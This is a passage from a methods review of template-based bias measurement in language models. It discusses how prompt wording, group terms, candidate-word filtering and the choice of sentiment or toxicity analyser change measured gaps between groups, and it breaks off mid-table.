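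Some verbs seem to carry a stereotype of their own. The ratio is 4.0 for "drove because" and 1.5 for "cried because", whatever the occupation. Alnegheimish and colleagues also replaced the occupation with "person", and the average difference in the small GPT-2 model fell only from 0.164 to 0.126. Most of the apparent link between occupations and men therefore came from the rest of the sentence. This is a good reason to include a control prompt for every template, as the BERT study does for every verb.

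Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote existing templates without changing their basic meaning. One of their tests examines a sentiment classifier, using ready-made sentences rather than text generated by a language model. A typical rewrite changed "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" to "[Person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They sorted templates by whether the classifier scored sentences about men significantly higher, sentences about women significantly higher, or neither. Of 40 rewritten templates, 13 fell into a different category from the original.

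That count probably overstates the instability. In 12 of the 13 cases, the result changed between "men higher" and "no significant difference", which can happen with a tiny change in the gap. Only one template reversed the direction. The carrier sentence still matters when averaging sentiment, because an analyser may have a gender gap with one phrasing and none with another.

In a second test, Seshadri and colleagues applied the pronoun method of Kurita and colleagues to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They measured the share of character traits that the model linked more strongly to men than to women.

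| Template | Positive traits linked to men | Negative traits linked to men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| [Person] is [trait] | 22% | 21% |
| [Person] was [trait] | 67% | 71% |
| [Person] can be described as [trait] | 6% | 3% |

Changing "is" to "was" more than tripled the shares for both positive and negative traits, so the choice of verb matters a lot when the measure is used to decide whether a model associates traits with men. But the two shares never differed by more than about 4 percentage points, and all three templates lead to roughly the same conclusion, that the model doesn't link men to better traits than women. A wording change can therefore make one measure unreliable and leave another almost unaffected, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how much a gap in sentiment between groups would change.

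The choice between the same two verbs also changed a result in DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models*. Gender bias fell slightly as the models got larger when the template was "The [occupation] was a [gender word]", but not when "was" was changed to "is". A researcher who used only the first template might have concluded that larger models are less biased.

### Recent models

Models that follow instructions sometimes change their answer when a question is reworded, although they might be expected to recognise both phrasings as the same question. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypical statements, and put the question in five equivalent ways. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the combinations of model and statement.

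Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because the models sometimes answered the same prompt differently. In a matched comparison, an average of 10.5% of answers changed across three different wordings, and 6.3% changed across three identical prompts. Wording therefore has its own effect, but it is much smaller than 17.1%. The share of biased answers varied by 5 to 14 percentage points across the five wordings, depending on the model. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same for four of the wordings and changed more for the fifth.

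Gan and colleagues also examined how best to use a fixed number of responses. Their full test has 360 templates that vary in wording, task, the model's role, point of view and tone. They took the average over all 360 templates as the target and checked how closely 200 responses per model could match it. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulated tests.

| How the 200 responses were chosen | Average error (percentage points) | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
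| --- | --- | --- |
| One template, all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Equal weight for each of 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Spreading the same number of responses across many templates cut the error by more than 80%, and carefully balancing the templates added little to choosing them at random. A change of verb alone would probably cause an error smaller than 10.63, because the templates also differ in many other ways. The error is measured against the average of the templates that Gan and colleagues wrote, and another set could have a different average. Their scores count choices between fixed answers, not sentiment, so the sizes of these errors don't carry over to averaged sentiment. But spreading the responses helped because one template is a poor guide to the average of many whenever templates differ, and that also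 applies to averaged sentiment.

Not every result changes with the wording. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), two commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, rated 500 places on questions such as how smart the residents are. The researchers tried four variations of the prompt, including a different scale and a reversed one, and neither model showed less bias only with the original wording. GPT-6 Luna's bias score was near zero because its ratings stayed close to 5 out of 10 almost everywhere. A model that gives every place the same rating will get a stable score with any template, just as a chatbot that writes cheerfully about everyone will have a stable sentiment gap near zero.

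Changing the kind of question can matter more than rephrasing it. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models either about one person ("Should the school hire Mary?") or about two people at once ("Who should be hired?", with Mary and James as options). They measured the gap between groups or stereotypes on a scale from −1 to 1. For gender, questions about one person gave gaps of little more than 0.1 on three of the five main benchmarks. On one of those three, which uses stereotypes from Reddit, questions about two people gave gaps between 0.51 and 0.82 in the ten main models.

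Part of the increase may come from the forced choice, which can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time. But averaged sentiment tests also involve one person at a time, so a small sentiment gap may not predict what a model will do when it has to choose between two people. Marcuzzi and colleagues and Gan and colleagues both measured choices rather than the tone of generated text.

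### Treating verbs as a sample

To measure how a model writes about disabled people in general, a researcher should treat the 14 verbs as a sample of the many that could follow "The deaf person". The analysis should then allow for having tested only some verbs, just as a survey analysis allows for having asked only some of the population.

A mixed-effects model is a regression that separates the average effect being studied from variation between the sampled items. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used one to test whether BERT and similar models link character traits to men or women. Their regression estimates the effect of gender while allowing some templates and trait words to have higher scores than others.

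This handles the verb effect $\beta_v$ from the earlier formula but not the interaction, because it assumes that the gender gap is the same for every template. Shrestha and colleagues' own results show that this assumption can fail. With templates such as "my father is a cautious person", the larger BERT model linked words for empathy much more strongly to men, with a score of 2.49. With templates containing the word "personality", such as "my father possesses a cautious personality", the score was only 0.07. The score for all the templates together was 0.99, which describes neither type well. These scores measure word associations, not sentiment, but a sentiment gap could vary between verbs in the same way.

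For averaged sentiment, the regression should therefore let the gap itself vary by verb. With two groups, the gap for verb *v* becomes

$$\Delta_v = \delta + d_v ,$$

where $\delta$ is the average gap over all verbs of this kind, and $d_v$ is the amount by which one verb departs from it. In the notation of lme4, the software that Shrestha and colleagues used, this is `score ~ group + (1 + group | verb)`, whereas their version corresponds to `(1 | verb)`. The regression then reports both the average gap and the standard deviation of $d_v$. If the average gap is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.01, nearly every verb gives a negative gap. If the standard deviation is 0.15, more than a third of verbs would give a positive one.

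Resampling by verb is simpler and makes fewer assumptions. The researcher draws 14 verbs at random from the list of 14, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean gap for that selection. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means gives an approximate confidence interval. The researcher needs to draw whole verbs rather than individual sentences because sentences with the same verb are related. An even simpler check is to leave out one verb at a time, as in the example with three gaps, where the sign changed.

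*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes both checks for models that answer questions about pictures, using templates instead of verbs. When the researchers left out a template, the gender and race effects kept the same direction in nearly all settings.

These methods cannot make up for an unrepresentative list of verbs. If half of the verbs are about teaching and managing, a confidence interval applies only to lists with a similar emphasis. The methods also work poorly with only three or four verbs, because so few gaps give a poor estimate of how much gaps vary.

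### More templates or more completions

With a fixed budget, a researcher can write more templates or generate more completions for each one. For the sentiment test in *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's researchers filled templates with terms for groups such as religions and occupations, generated completions of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from models of different sizes, and used Google's analyser to score the completions without the prompts. They tried 100 and 800 completions per prompt in early experiments, then chose 100 with a larger set of templates because this gave slightly less noisy trends in the mean scores.

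A short calculation shows why. Suppose a test uses *V* templates and *n* completions per template for each of two groups. If gaps vary between templates with a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$, and individual completions vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average gap is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{V} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Vn}} .$$

More completions per template reduce only the second term, while more templates reduce both. The next table uses invented but plausible values of 0.12 for $\sigma_d$ (the spread in the example with three verbs) and 0.4 for $\sigma$. Each row uses 800 completions per group.

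| Templates | Completions per template | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.047 |
| 80 | 10 | 0.024 |

With eight templates, even an unlimited number of completions would reduce the standard error only from 0.047 to 0.042. Earlier tests, such as the GPT-3 race test and those by Huang and colleagues, often used 800 or 1,000 completions per prompt but no more than ten templates. Small samples inflate the Wasserstein distance, so large ones make sense for that measure. For a difference between means, it would have been better to use far fewer completions per prompt and more templates.

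The new templates must differ from one another for this to work. Eighty paraphrases of "The person feels" would have similar gaps, so they would count as far fewer than 80 independent templates. The templates also have to make sense for every group, which takes more effort than generating another thousand completions.

Even a precise average should come with the results for each verb, ideally in a plot that shows each verb's gap from its own control, with the margin of error. Readers could then see reversals like the one Sheng and colleagues found between respect and occupation prompts, and choose their own weights for the verbs. A company that uses a model to write job references has more reason to care about "leads" and "supervises" than about "feels", while the developer of a story-writing app may care more about "feels".

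## How group terms, candidate words and the sentiment analyser change the result

A connecting verb's own effect cancels out of the gap between groups' average scores, but the effects of the group terms, the candidate words kept for scoring and the sentiment analyser's vocabulary may not. Each of these can lower one group's average without changing another's.

### Respectful and offensive phrases

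Most groups have several names. Hutchinson and colleagues collected 56 English phrases for disabled people and sorted them into 22 recommended and 34 non-recommended ones. The recommended phrases include "a wheelchair user". The non-recommended ones include "a wheelchair-bound person" and "a disabled person", although many disabled people use the second phrase to describe themselves.

These phrases were inserted into Reddit sentences, which were scored with both Google's sentiment analyser and Perspective, a tool that rates the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 1. Recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by 0.007 on average and non-recommended phrases by 0.057, about eight times as much.

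Even recommended phrases can greatly change the score of a short sentence. Perspective gave "I am a tall person" a toxicity score of 0.03, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62.

The results also vary by type of disability:

| Phrases about | Sentiment change, recommended | Sentiment change, non-recommended | Toxicity change, recommended | Toxicity change, non-recommended |
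| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronic illness | −0.09 | −0.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mental health | −0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hearing | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mobility | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Down's syndrome | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For Down's syndrome, the respectful phrase lowered the sentiment score far more than an old slur did. The slur raised the toxicity score but barely changed the sentiment score, perhaps because the word rarely referred to people in the sentiment analyser's training data. Researchers therefore can't assume that a polite term will affect a sentiment score less than a slur.

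These figures describe the two classifiers, not a language model. Hutchinson and colleagues used only the recommended phrases when they had BERT fill in blanks, so their study doesn't show whether offensive phrases lead BERT to produce more negative words.

### "Disabled" and "with a disability"

Magee and colleagues tested how phrasing affects generated text. "Disabled" had the lowest average sentiment of their disability terms, and the person-first terms (such as "with OCD") averaged 0.30, compared with about 0.26 for the identity-first terms (such as "deaf"). No condition appears in both forms, so the comparison can't separate the effect of phrasing from that of the type of disability.

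A fairer test compares "disabled" with "with a disability", which mean the same thing. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the person-first phrase "with a disability" consistently scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that person-first wording itself improves the score.

Magee and colleagues also warn against using such a result as a fix. A developer could replace "disabled person" with "person with a disability" before the prompt reaches the model, and the measured bias might shrink. But this would not change the model, and it would override the words some users choose for themselves.

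### Long labels and long sentences

Group terms also differ in length. Across all their prompts, Magee and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.07) between prompt length and sentiment. In their regression, which also controls for the length of the generated sentence, the longest prompts score 0.144 higher than the shortest, other things being equal. Naming a disability changes the score by less, lowering it by 0.077.

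The prompts range from 5 characters ("A man") to about 52. The term "with Down Syndrome" is ten characters longer than "disabled", and if the effect of length is real and constant, that difference accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.12 gap between the two terms.

The effect of length may not be real, however. The regression doesn't control for which disability a prompt names, so if "with Down Syndrome" scores well for some other reason, part of that advantage will look like an effect of length. Long labels also tend to be formal, and Magee and colleagues suggest that such labels steer the model towards academic or encyclopaedic writing. If so, the cause is the kind of text rather than the number of letters.

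The length of the generated sentence is more strongly linked to sentiment, with longer sentences being more negative. Adjusting for length can remove some of the bias the test is meant to find, because length depends partly on the group term. If "Muslim" leads a model to write long, news-style sentences about arrests, their length is part of how the model treats the group.

### Groups that usually go unnamed

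Writers tend to mention a characteristic when it is unexpected. They write "a green banana" but usually just "a banana" for a yellow one. Linguists call the version with the extra word "marked" and the default "unmarked". In American English, "CEO" has often implied a white man, while writers spell out "female CEO" or "Black CEO".

Templates that treat all group terms alike have a problem with the word "white". A language model has learned from a huge amount of text about white people, but most of it doesn't contain that word. The sentences that do are probably unusual, for instance because they discuss racial conflict. "The white person feels" is therefore a stranger prompt than "The person feels".

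In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) examined the problem in language models they had trained to classify sentiment. The test sentences had known labels and differed only in the racial term. For example, "It was a splendid show of [racial term] heritage" should count as positive for every group. The researchers measured how often a model labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative, and compared each group's error rate with the average across groups.

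On the template set that includes this sentence, most models misread sentences with "White" as negative more often than average, and all models misread them as positive less often than average. The pattern was broadly similar on two other template sets, and when the researchers asked models for the sentiment without training them first. It also appeared for "heterosexual" and, less clearly, for male terms, which also refer to groups that writers rarely name.

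Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models are reacting to unusual wording rather than to white people. This is plausible but doesn't fully explain the results, because sentences about African Americans produced similar errors in several models, even though writers do state the label "African American". The sentence counts also imply that the tests represented white people with a single adjective, so a quirk of that word, which is also the name of a colour, could have driven the result. The researchers call markedness a hypothesis and say that a proper test would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently.

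The problem may also be smaller in newer models. Averaged over the three sets of templates, the largest difference between groups in the rate of false negative labels was 0.207 for Llama 2 13B and 0.020 for Llama 3 8B.

*Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, points to a similar pattern in generated text. Completions from GPT-3 and Gopher generally scored lower when the prompt used "white" than when it used other racial terms. "Black" still scored lowest in five of the seven GPT-3 models, so unusual wording doesn't explain that result.

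Disability tests have the same difficulty with "hearing person", "non-disabled" and "neurotypical". Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2022), in *A Study of Implicit Language Model Bias Against People With Disabilities*, note that such terms are used mostly by disabled people. A prompt about a "neurotypical person" may therefore bring up disability even though that person isn't disabled.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing marked and unmarked versions of the same text, such as "a White CEO" and "a CEO". Adding "a Black CEO" lets a researcher separate two effects. If both racial terms lower the score equally, the model is reacting to the mention of race. If "Black" lowers it more than "White" does, the two groups differ even when both are named. The unmarked version is not a substitute for the white group, though, because some of the CEOs in the training text are not white.

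### How many words to keep, and how to weight them

With BERT, the researcher decides how many of the top-ranked candidate words to use. Hutchinson and colleagues kept the top ten, and Hassan and colleagues also started from ten words per prompt in *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination*. Neither study describes weighting the words by probability, so the tenth word counts as much as the first.

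Suppose BERT's top two words for a prompt are "good", with a probability of 0.30 and a sentiment score of 0.6, and "dead", with a probability of 0.02 and a score of −0.8. The unweighted mean is

$$\frac{0.6 + (-0.8)}{2} = -0.10 .$$

Weighting each score by the word's probability gives

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.6 + 0.02 \times (-0.8)}{0.30 + 0.02} = \frac{0.164}{0.32} \approx 0.51 .$$

The same two predictions look slightly negative or clearly positive, depending on the weighting. If the researcher had kept only the top word, the score would have been 0.6.

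An unweighted mean can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the same two words come up for a second group, but "good" has a probability of 0.05 and "dead" 0.20. The unweighted mean is again −0.10, so the gap between the groups is zero. The weighted mean for the second group is −0.52, which makes the gap more than 1.

The better method depends on what the researcher wants to know. If users will see text that a model writes by drawing words at random, the mean weighted by probability is closer to what they will read. If a phone keyboard shows its top three suggestions, users see all three however small their probabilities, so an unweighted mean of those three makes more sense.

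Weighting words by probability can let one very likely word determine the whole score. The top ten words may also cover 80% of the total probability for one group and 20% for another, so it helps to report that share alongside the mean.

With GPT models, random drawing weights the words automatically, because likelier words are drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the drawing favours likely words. At a temperature of τ, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The next table applies this to the first pair of probabilities for "good" and "dead".

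| Weighting | Mean sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.51 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | −0.10 |

As the sampling temperature rises, the kept words approach equal probability, so taking their unweighted mean score is like sampling from them at an infinitely high temperature. A test that averages BERT's top ten words equally therefore gives unlikely words far more influence than a typical test of a GPT model does.

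### What filtering removes

Hassan and colleagues checked the 211,820 words that BERT predicted by hand and kept 83,268 (39%). They removed punctuation marks, then function words that made the sentence ungrammatical, and finally a few repeated or blank predictions, such as "perceives perceives".

Some filtering is sensible, because a sentiment score for "The person feels the" means little. But the filtering leaves fewer than four words per sentence on average. At that rate, the 14 sentences of the control set would have kept about 55 words in total.

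Filtering can create a gap if it removes more words for one group than for another. In this invented example, BERT predicts the same number of negative words for both groups, each with a score of −0.5:

| | Negative words | Neutral words | Function words (removed) | Mean of the words kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 2 | 2 | 6 | −0.25 |
| Group B | 2 | 6 | 2 | −0.125 |

Group A has the lower mean only because fewer neutral words remained to dilute the negative ones. The mean can also hide a difference. If group B's predictions were four negative words, four neutral ones and two function words, its mean would also be −0.25, and the gap would disappear even though BERT had produced twice as many negative words for group B.

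Readers can correct the averages if the researcher publishes how many words were kept for each group. If the removed words count as neutral, the mean score over all ten predictions is the mean score of the kept words multiplied by the share kept. In the first example, this gives −0.10 for both groups.

Hassan and colleagues don't report the number of discarded words for each set, so nobody can apply this correction to their averages. The missing counts matter most for set E, the prompts with three labels, which had an unexpectedly mild mean. Its scores also varied less than those of the prompts with disability and gender terms (variance 0.017 compared with 0.045). Both results would follow if more neutral words had remained after filtering in set E, or if BERT had simply predicted more neutral words there. Telling these explanations apart would require the discarded words.

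The people who checked the words "in context" could see the group term. Someone who expects negative words after "person with a mental illness" may judge a borderline prediction differently. Hiding the group term would prevent this. Going further down BERT's ranking until every prompt has ten usable words would equalise the counts, but it would also bring in less likely words.

### Two tools, two directions

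In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) scored the same generated text with different sentiment analysers. They had GPT-2 write 20 completions for each gender prompt in BOLD, then divided the mean sentiment for female prompts by the mean for male prompts. A ratio above 1 means the text about women scored as more positive. VADER gave 1.03 and a tool based on DistilBERT gave 0.94.

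Both ratios are close to 1, and Akyürek and colleagues give no margins of error for them, so the change of direction could be due to small differences. A footnote for the second tool links to a version of DistilBERT trained on SQuAD, a collection of reading questions. That model finds the answer to a question in a passage and doesn't rate sentiment. Either the link is wrong, or the researchers used an unsuitable model and the 0.94 doesn't measure sentiment.

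The same caution applies to the last column of their GPT-3 results, which used five completions per prompt. HONEST is a set of short templates such as "The woman is the most". All the figures are ratios of female to male scores, and a toxicity ratio above 1 is worse for women.

| Prompts | Temperature | Tokens generated | Regard | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective) | Sentiment (VADER) | Sentiment (DistilBERT) |
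| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOLD | 1.0 | 10 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| BOLD | 1.0 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.62 | 0.83 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.97 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| HONEST | 1.0 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| HONEST | 1.0 | 30 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| HONEST | 0.6 | 10 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
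| HONEST | 0.6 | 30 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 1.31 |

The toxicity columns are better evidence that the choice of tool matters, because Detoxify and Perspective both rate toxicity. On the BOLD prompts, Detoxify rated the text about women at least 60% more toxic than the text about men, while Perspective rated it about 16% less toxic. On the HONEST prompts, both tools rated the text about women as more toxic.

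VADER's ratio also depends more on the prompts than on the settings. It is between 1.19 and 1.27 for BOLD and between 0.98 and 1.07 for HONEST, whatever the temperature and length. Part of the difference may come from the tone of the prompts, because Akyürek and colleagues, like the Llama 2 team, scored each prompt together with its completion. They did this because sentiment tools are not designed for sentence fragments.

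Ratios are a poor way to compare sentiment between groups. A group's mean VADER score can be close to zero, so means of 0.04 and 0.02 give a ratio of 2 although they differ by only 0.02. If one mean is negative, the ratio has no sensible meaning. Using the difference between means avoids both problems.

### Length, temperature and the choice of samples

Most of the other effects Akyürek and colleagues report concern toxicity and may not carry over to sentiment. For GPT-2 on BOLD, the female-to-male toxicity ratio rose from 1.07 with ten generated tokens to 1.43 with fifty, while the sentiment ratio barely changed. With HONEST prompts, the toxicity ratio fell from 1.27 to 1.23, so the apparent effect of length depends on the prompt set.

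With ten tokens, text about Sikhism was 18 times as toxic as text about Hinduism, and with forty it was 3.8 times as toxic. A ratio as large as 18 probably means that the toxicity for Hinduism was close to zero, in which case a few sentences can change the ratio enormously.

Changing the temperature could reverse the direction of the measured bias. With ten tokens, GPT-2's text was more toxic for men at a temperature of 0.6 and more toxic for women at 1.0. The number of completions counted also affected the result. When the researchers counted only the most toxic of the 20 completions for each prompt, text about Hispanic and Latino Americans was 1.32 times as toxic as text about European Americans. When they counted the ten most toxic, the ratio fell to 1.05.

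A company that fears one terrible output has good reason to look at the worst of 20 completions, while an average describes what a typical user sees. Results from the two methods can't be compared, and a study that reports the worst sample will tend to find larger gaps.

Akyürek and colleagues also found toxic completions that were not hostile to the group in the prompt. One describes a bride as a rape victim and has a toxicity score of 0.98. In another, the prompt mentions "the ladies" but the insult, "he's a fool", is about a man. Both count as toxic text about women. Averaged sentiment has the same weakness, because the analyser scores negative words without identifying whom they refer to.

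As an additional test, they recommend turning the prompt around. For example, the researcher counts how often the model continues "Math is difficult for" with a word for women or for men. The prompt's grammar then links the unflattering statement to the group, so there is less doubt about whom it describes.

### Bias in the analysers themselves

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) gives clear early evidence that sentiment tools score sentences differently depending on the group mentioned. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used eleven templates to write 8,640 short sentences, and had 219 systems score them as part of a competition on emotions in tweets. Many of the sentences form pairs, such as "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". The competitors didn't know what these sentences were for.

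More than 75% of the systems tended to give higher scores to one gender or race. Of 46 systems that rated anger, 21 found more anger in the sentences about women, 13 found more in those about men, and 12 showed no significant difference. The average differences were below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some systems had differences as high as 0.34. A difference of 0.03 is comparable to the gap between disability terms and the control in the BERT study. It equals 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, and that gap was 0.075.

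The blog post *Sentiment and Bias* repeated the test on later, freely available analysers. One trained on film reviews labelled 36% of the sad sentences with European American names as negative, and 29% of those with African American names. It labelled two thirds of all the sad sentences as positive, so its general inaccuracy was a bigger problem than its bias. A stronger model labelled about 82% of the sad sentences as negative for each set of names.

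Disability terms have larger effects. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (Venkit and Wilson, 2021) compares four kinds of terms in the same sentences: clinical terms (such as "hearing loss" and "depression"), everyday terms (such as "deaf" and "blind"), non-disabled terms (such as "neurotypical"), and ordinary adjectives (such as "tall" and "muscular"). The table shows each tool's mean score for five templates without emotion words, such as "I have a [term] friend". The means were calculated for this report from the published results for each template.

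| Analyser | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Non-disabled terms | Ordinary adjectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VADER | −0.22 | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Google | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| DistilBERT | −0.70 | −0.38 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

All four tools scored at least one kind of disability term lower than ordinary adjectives, but they differed in which terms they scored as negative. VADER scored clinical terms lowest, probably because they contain words like "loss" that are negative in most other contexts. TextBlob scored those terms as neutral and gave lower scores to "blind", "deaf" and "autistic". A researcher using TextBlob could therefore conclude that clinical language is safer, while one using VADER could conclude the opposite.

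On a scale from −1 to 1, DistilBERT scored "They are parents of a [term] child" at −0.92 with clinical terms and 0.98 with ordinary adjectives. The gap is this large partly because the classifier tends to give extreme scores.

A carrier sentence avoids this problem for single words. Removing the prompt before scoring is not enough for long answers, because the answer will usually mention the disability again.

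### Scores in different languages

The analyser's scores can also depend on the language of the text. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, scored 12,933 chatbot answers in eight languages to questions about brands. The classifier labelled 591 of the 1,620 English answers as negative (36%), but only 77 of the 11,313 answers in the other seven languages (0.7%).

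It is hard to believe that chatbots are fifty times as likely to be negative about the same brands in English. The classifier had learned sentiment from tweets in eight languages, and only English was also in the study, so it may have recognised criticism in English and missed it in Estonian or Polish. The English answers may also have differed in content. Nobody rated the answers by hand, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

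Żatuchin works for a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but the paper is unusually critical of such measurements and withdraws several results from an earlier version.

The study shows the danger of comparing group gaps across languages, although it doesn't compare social groups itself. If an analyser labels nearly every Polish text as neutral, the gap between any two groups in Polish will be close to zero. Hu and colleagues found we/they gaps in English and Liu and colleagues found them in Chinese, but they used different classifiers, so the sizes of these gaps are not directly comparable either.

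### Checking the words and the analyser

The easiest check is to score the same text with a second analyser. It should be a different kind of tool, such as a trained classifier if the first was a word list, because similar tools may share the same error. Their scales differ, so the researcher can divide each gap by the standard deviation of the control set's scores before comparing them. If the gaps have opposite signs, the data don't support a conclusion about the direction of the bias. If they have the same sign, the result is more credible but could still be wrong, since VADER and DistilBERT both give lower scores to text containing clinical terms for disabilities.

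Human ratings of a sample can reveal an error that both tools share. If $\bar{H}_g$ is the mean human rating for group *g*, on the same scale as the analyser, and $b_g$ is the analyser's average error for that group, then

$$\bar{S}_a - \bar{S}_b = (\bar{H}_a - \bar{H}_b) + (b_a - b_b) .$$

The measured gap between two groups equals the gap human raters would find plus the difference between the analyser's average errors for each group. If the analyser scores every text 0.2 too low, the gap stays the same, but if it does so for only one group, the gap shifts by 0.2. A high overall correlation with human ratings, like those Huang and colleagues report, can't rule out such a shift. Researchers have to compare the analyser's errors group by group, ideally using raters who can't see the group term.

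The sample has to be larger than many researchers might expect. If the analyser's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two groups' average errors has a standard error of 0.08 with 50 texts per group, which is too large to measure a gap of 0.05 reliably. With 500 texts per group, it falls to 0.025.

Scoring the same completions with and without the group term shows how much of a gap comes from the analyser's reaction to the label. In a 2022 study, Venkit and colleagues gave BERT and GPT-2 sentences such as "The deafblind man has", using 100 connecting verbs, and removed the disability term before scoring the completed sentences with VADER. BERT predicted "changed" after "a man has" and "died" after "a deafblind man has".

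In both models, sentences generated from disability terms scored 0.06 lower than those with no label, while sentences from non-disabled terms scored 0.01 higher. The text VADER scored did not include the labels, so its low scores for clinical terms can't explain this gap. The design also implies about 300 unlabelled sentences per model, far more than the 14 in the study by Hassan and colleagues. The result is better evidence that BERT's predictions are more negative for disabled people, although here too VADER scored only short sentences.

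Researchers should publish the words they discard, with the prompt, the probability and the reason for each. Hassan and colleagues released their list of sentences, which is more than many studies do. With the discarded words as well, other researchers could count how many were removed for each group, try a different filter and check whether the gap remains.

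## Other ways to measure bias in generated text

Some alternatives to averaged sentiment keep the same kind of prompt but change the score, for example by counting offensive words. Others change the task or use a second language model to rate the text. Each avoids at least one weakness of sentiment scores but has others, and the measures often give different results for the same text.

### Counting hurtful words

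Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, had BERT and GPT-2 models complete templates such as "The woman dreams of being a ...". They then looked for the completions in HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words sorted into categories. They combined 15 templates with 28 terms for people, half of them male and half female, which gives 420 prompts in each of six languages. The HONEST score is the share of completions that contain a listed word:

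$$\text{HONEST} = \frac{1}{|T|\,K} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} h(c_{t,k}) .$$

Here *T* is the set of prompts, *K* is the number of completions kept for each prompt, and *h* is 1 if the completion contains a listed word and 0 otherwise. Unlike a sentiment score, the result also shows which kinds of insult a model uses for which group.

Nozza and colleagues report that the models produced a hurtful word 4.3% of the time. Words about prostitution appeared in 9% of completions for female terms and 1.4% for male terms. Words about homosexuality appeared in 4% of completions for male terms and 1.2% for female terms. Words about prostitution were more common for female terms in every language they tested, but the difference in words about homosexuality comes mostly from Italian and French. In English, words about homosexuality were slightly more common for female terms, though below 1% for both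 genders.

The percentages are less dependable than the contrasts between men and women. The 4.3% figure matches the published tables only as an average of the percentages for nine separate categories. The HONEST score, which counts hurtful words from any category, averages 6.8% over the 23 models with 20 completions per prompt. The category percentages also look too high for the overall scores. For English BERT models they add up to about 18%, but the overall scores are between 3% and 6%. A word can belong to several categories, but probably not to three or more on average.

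The main objection to the method is its word list. The Italian list has the male form of "moron" but not the female form, so the same insult is counted for men but not for women. Nozza and colleagues attribute the higher rate of derogatory words for men (12.3%, compared with 9.2% for women) to such gaps. Some listed words are not insults, such as "gay" in "he is gay". The method probably also misses stereotypes that contain no offensive word, such as "The woman likes to cry". *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) therefore adds a toxicity score for the whole sentence.

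The HONEST score also depends on the number of completions counted. One French model scored 18.6% when Nozza and colleagues kept only its top completion and 7.1% when they kept 20. For the smaller English BERT, the score rose from 1.2% to 3.6%. In *FairBelief* (2024), which applies HONEST to later models, the scores level off after about the 20th completion, so 20 is a sensible minimum when comparing models.

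### Several scores for the same text

Dhamala and colleagues scored the BOLD completions for sentiment, toxicity, regard, emotions such as joy and fear, and gender polarity. Gender polarity, which applies to the prompts about professions, measures whether a text contains more male or more female words. It can show which gender a model associates with a job even when the tone is neutral. Among GPT-2's texts about science and technology, 146 leaned male and 19 leaned female. Among those about healthcare and medicine, 43 leaned male and 68 leaned female. However, more than 90% of the texts about professions had no clear gender, so these ratios are based on few texts.

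Dhamala and colleagues also checked three of the scores against human labels. At least three crowd workers labelled each text, with names and group terms hidden.

| Score | Texts rated | Rank correlation with people | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
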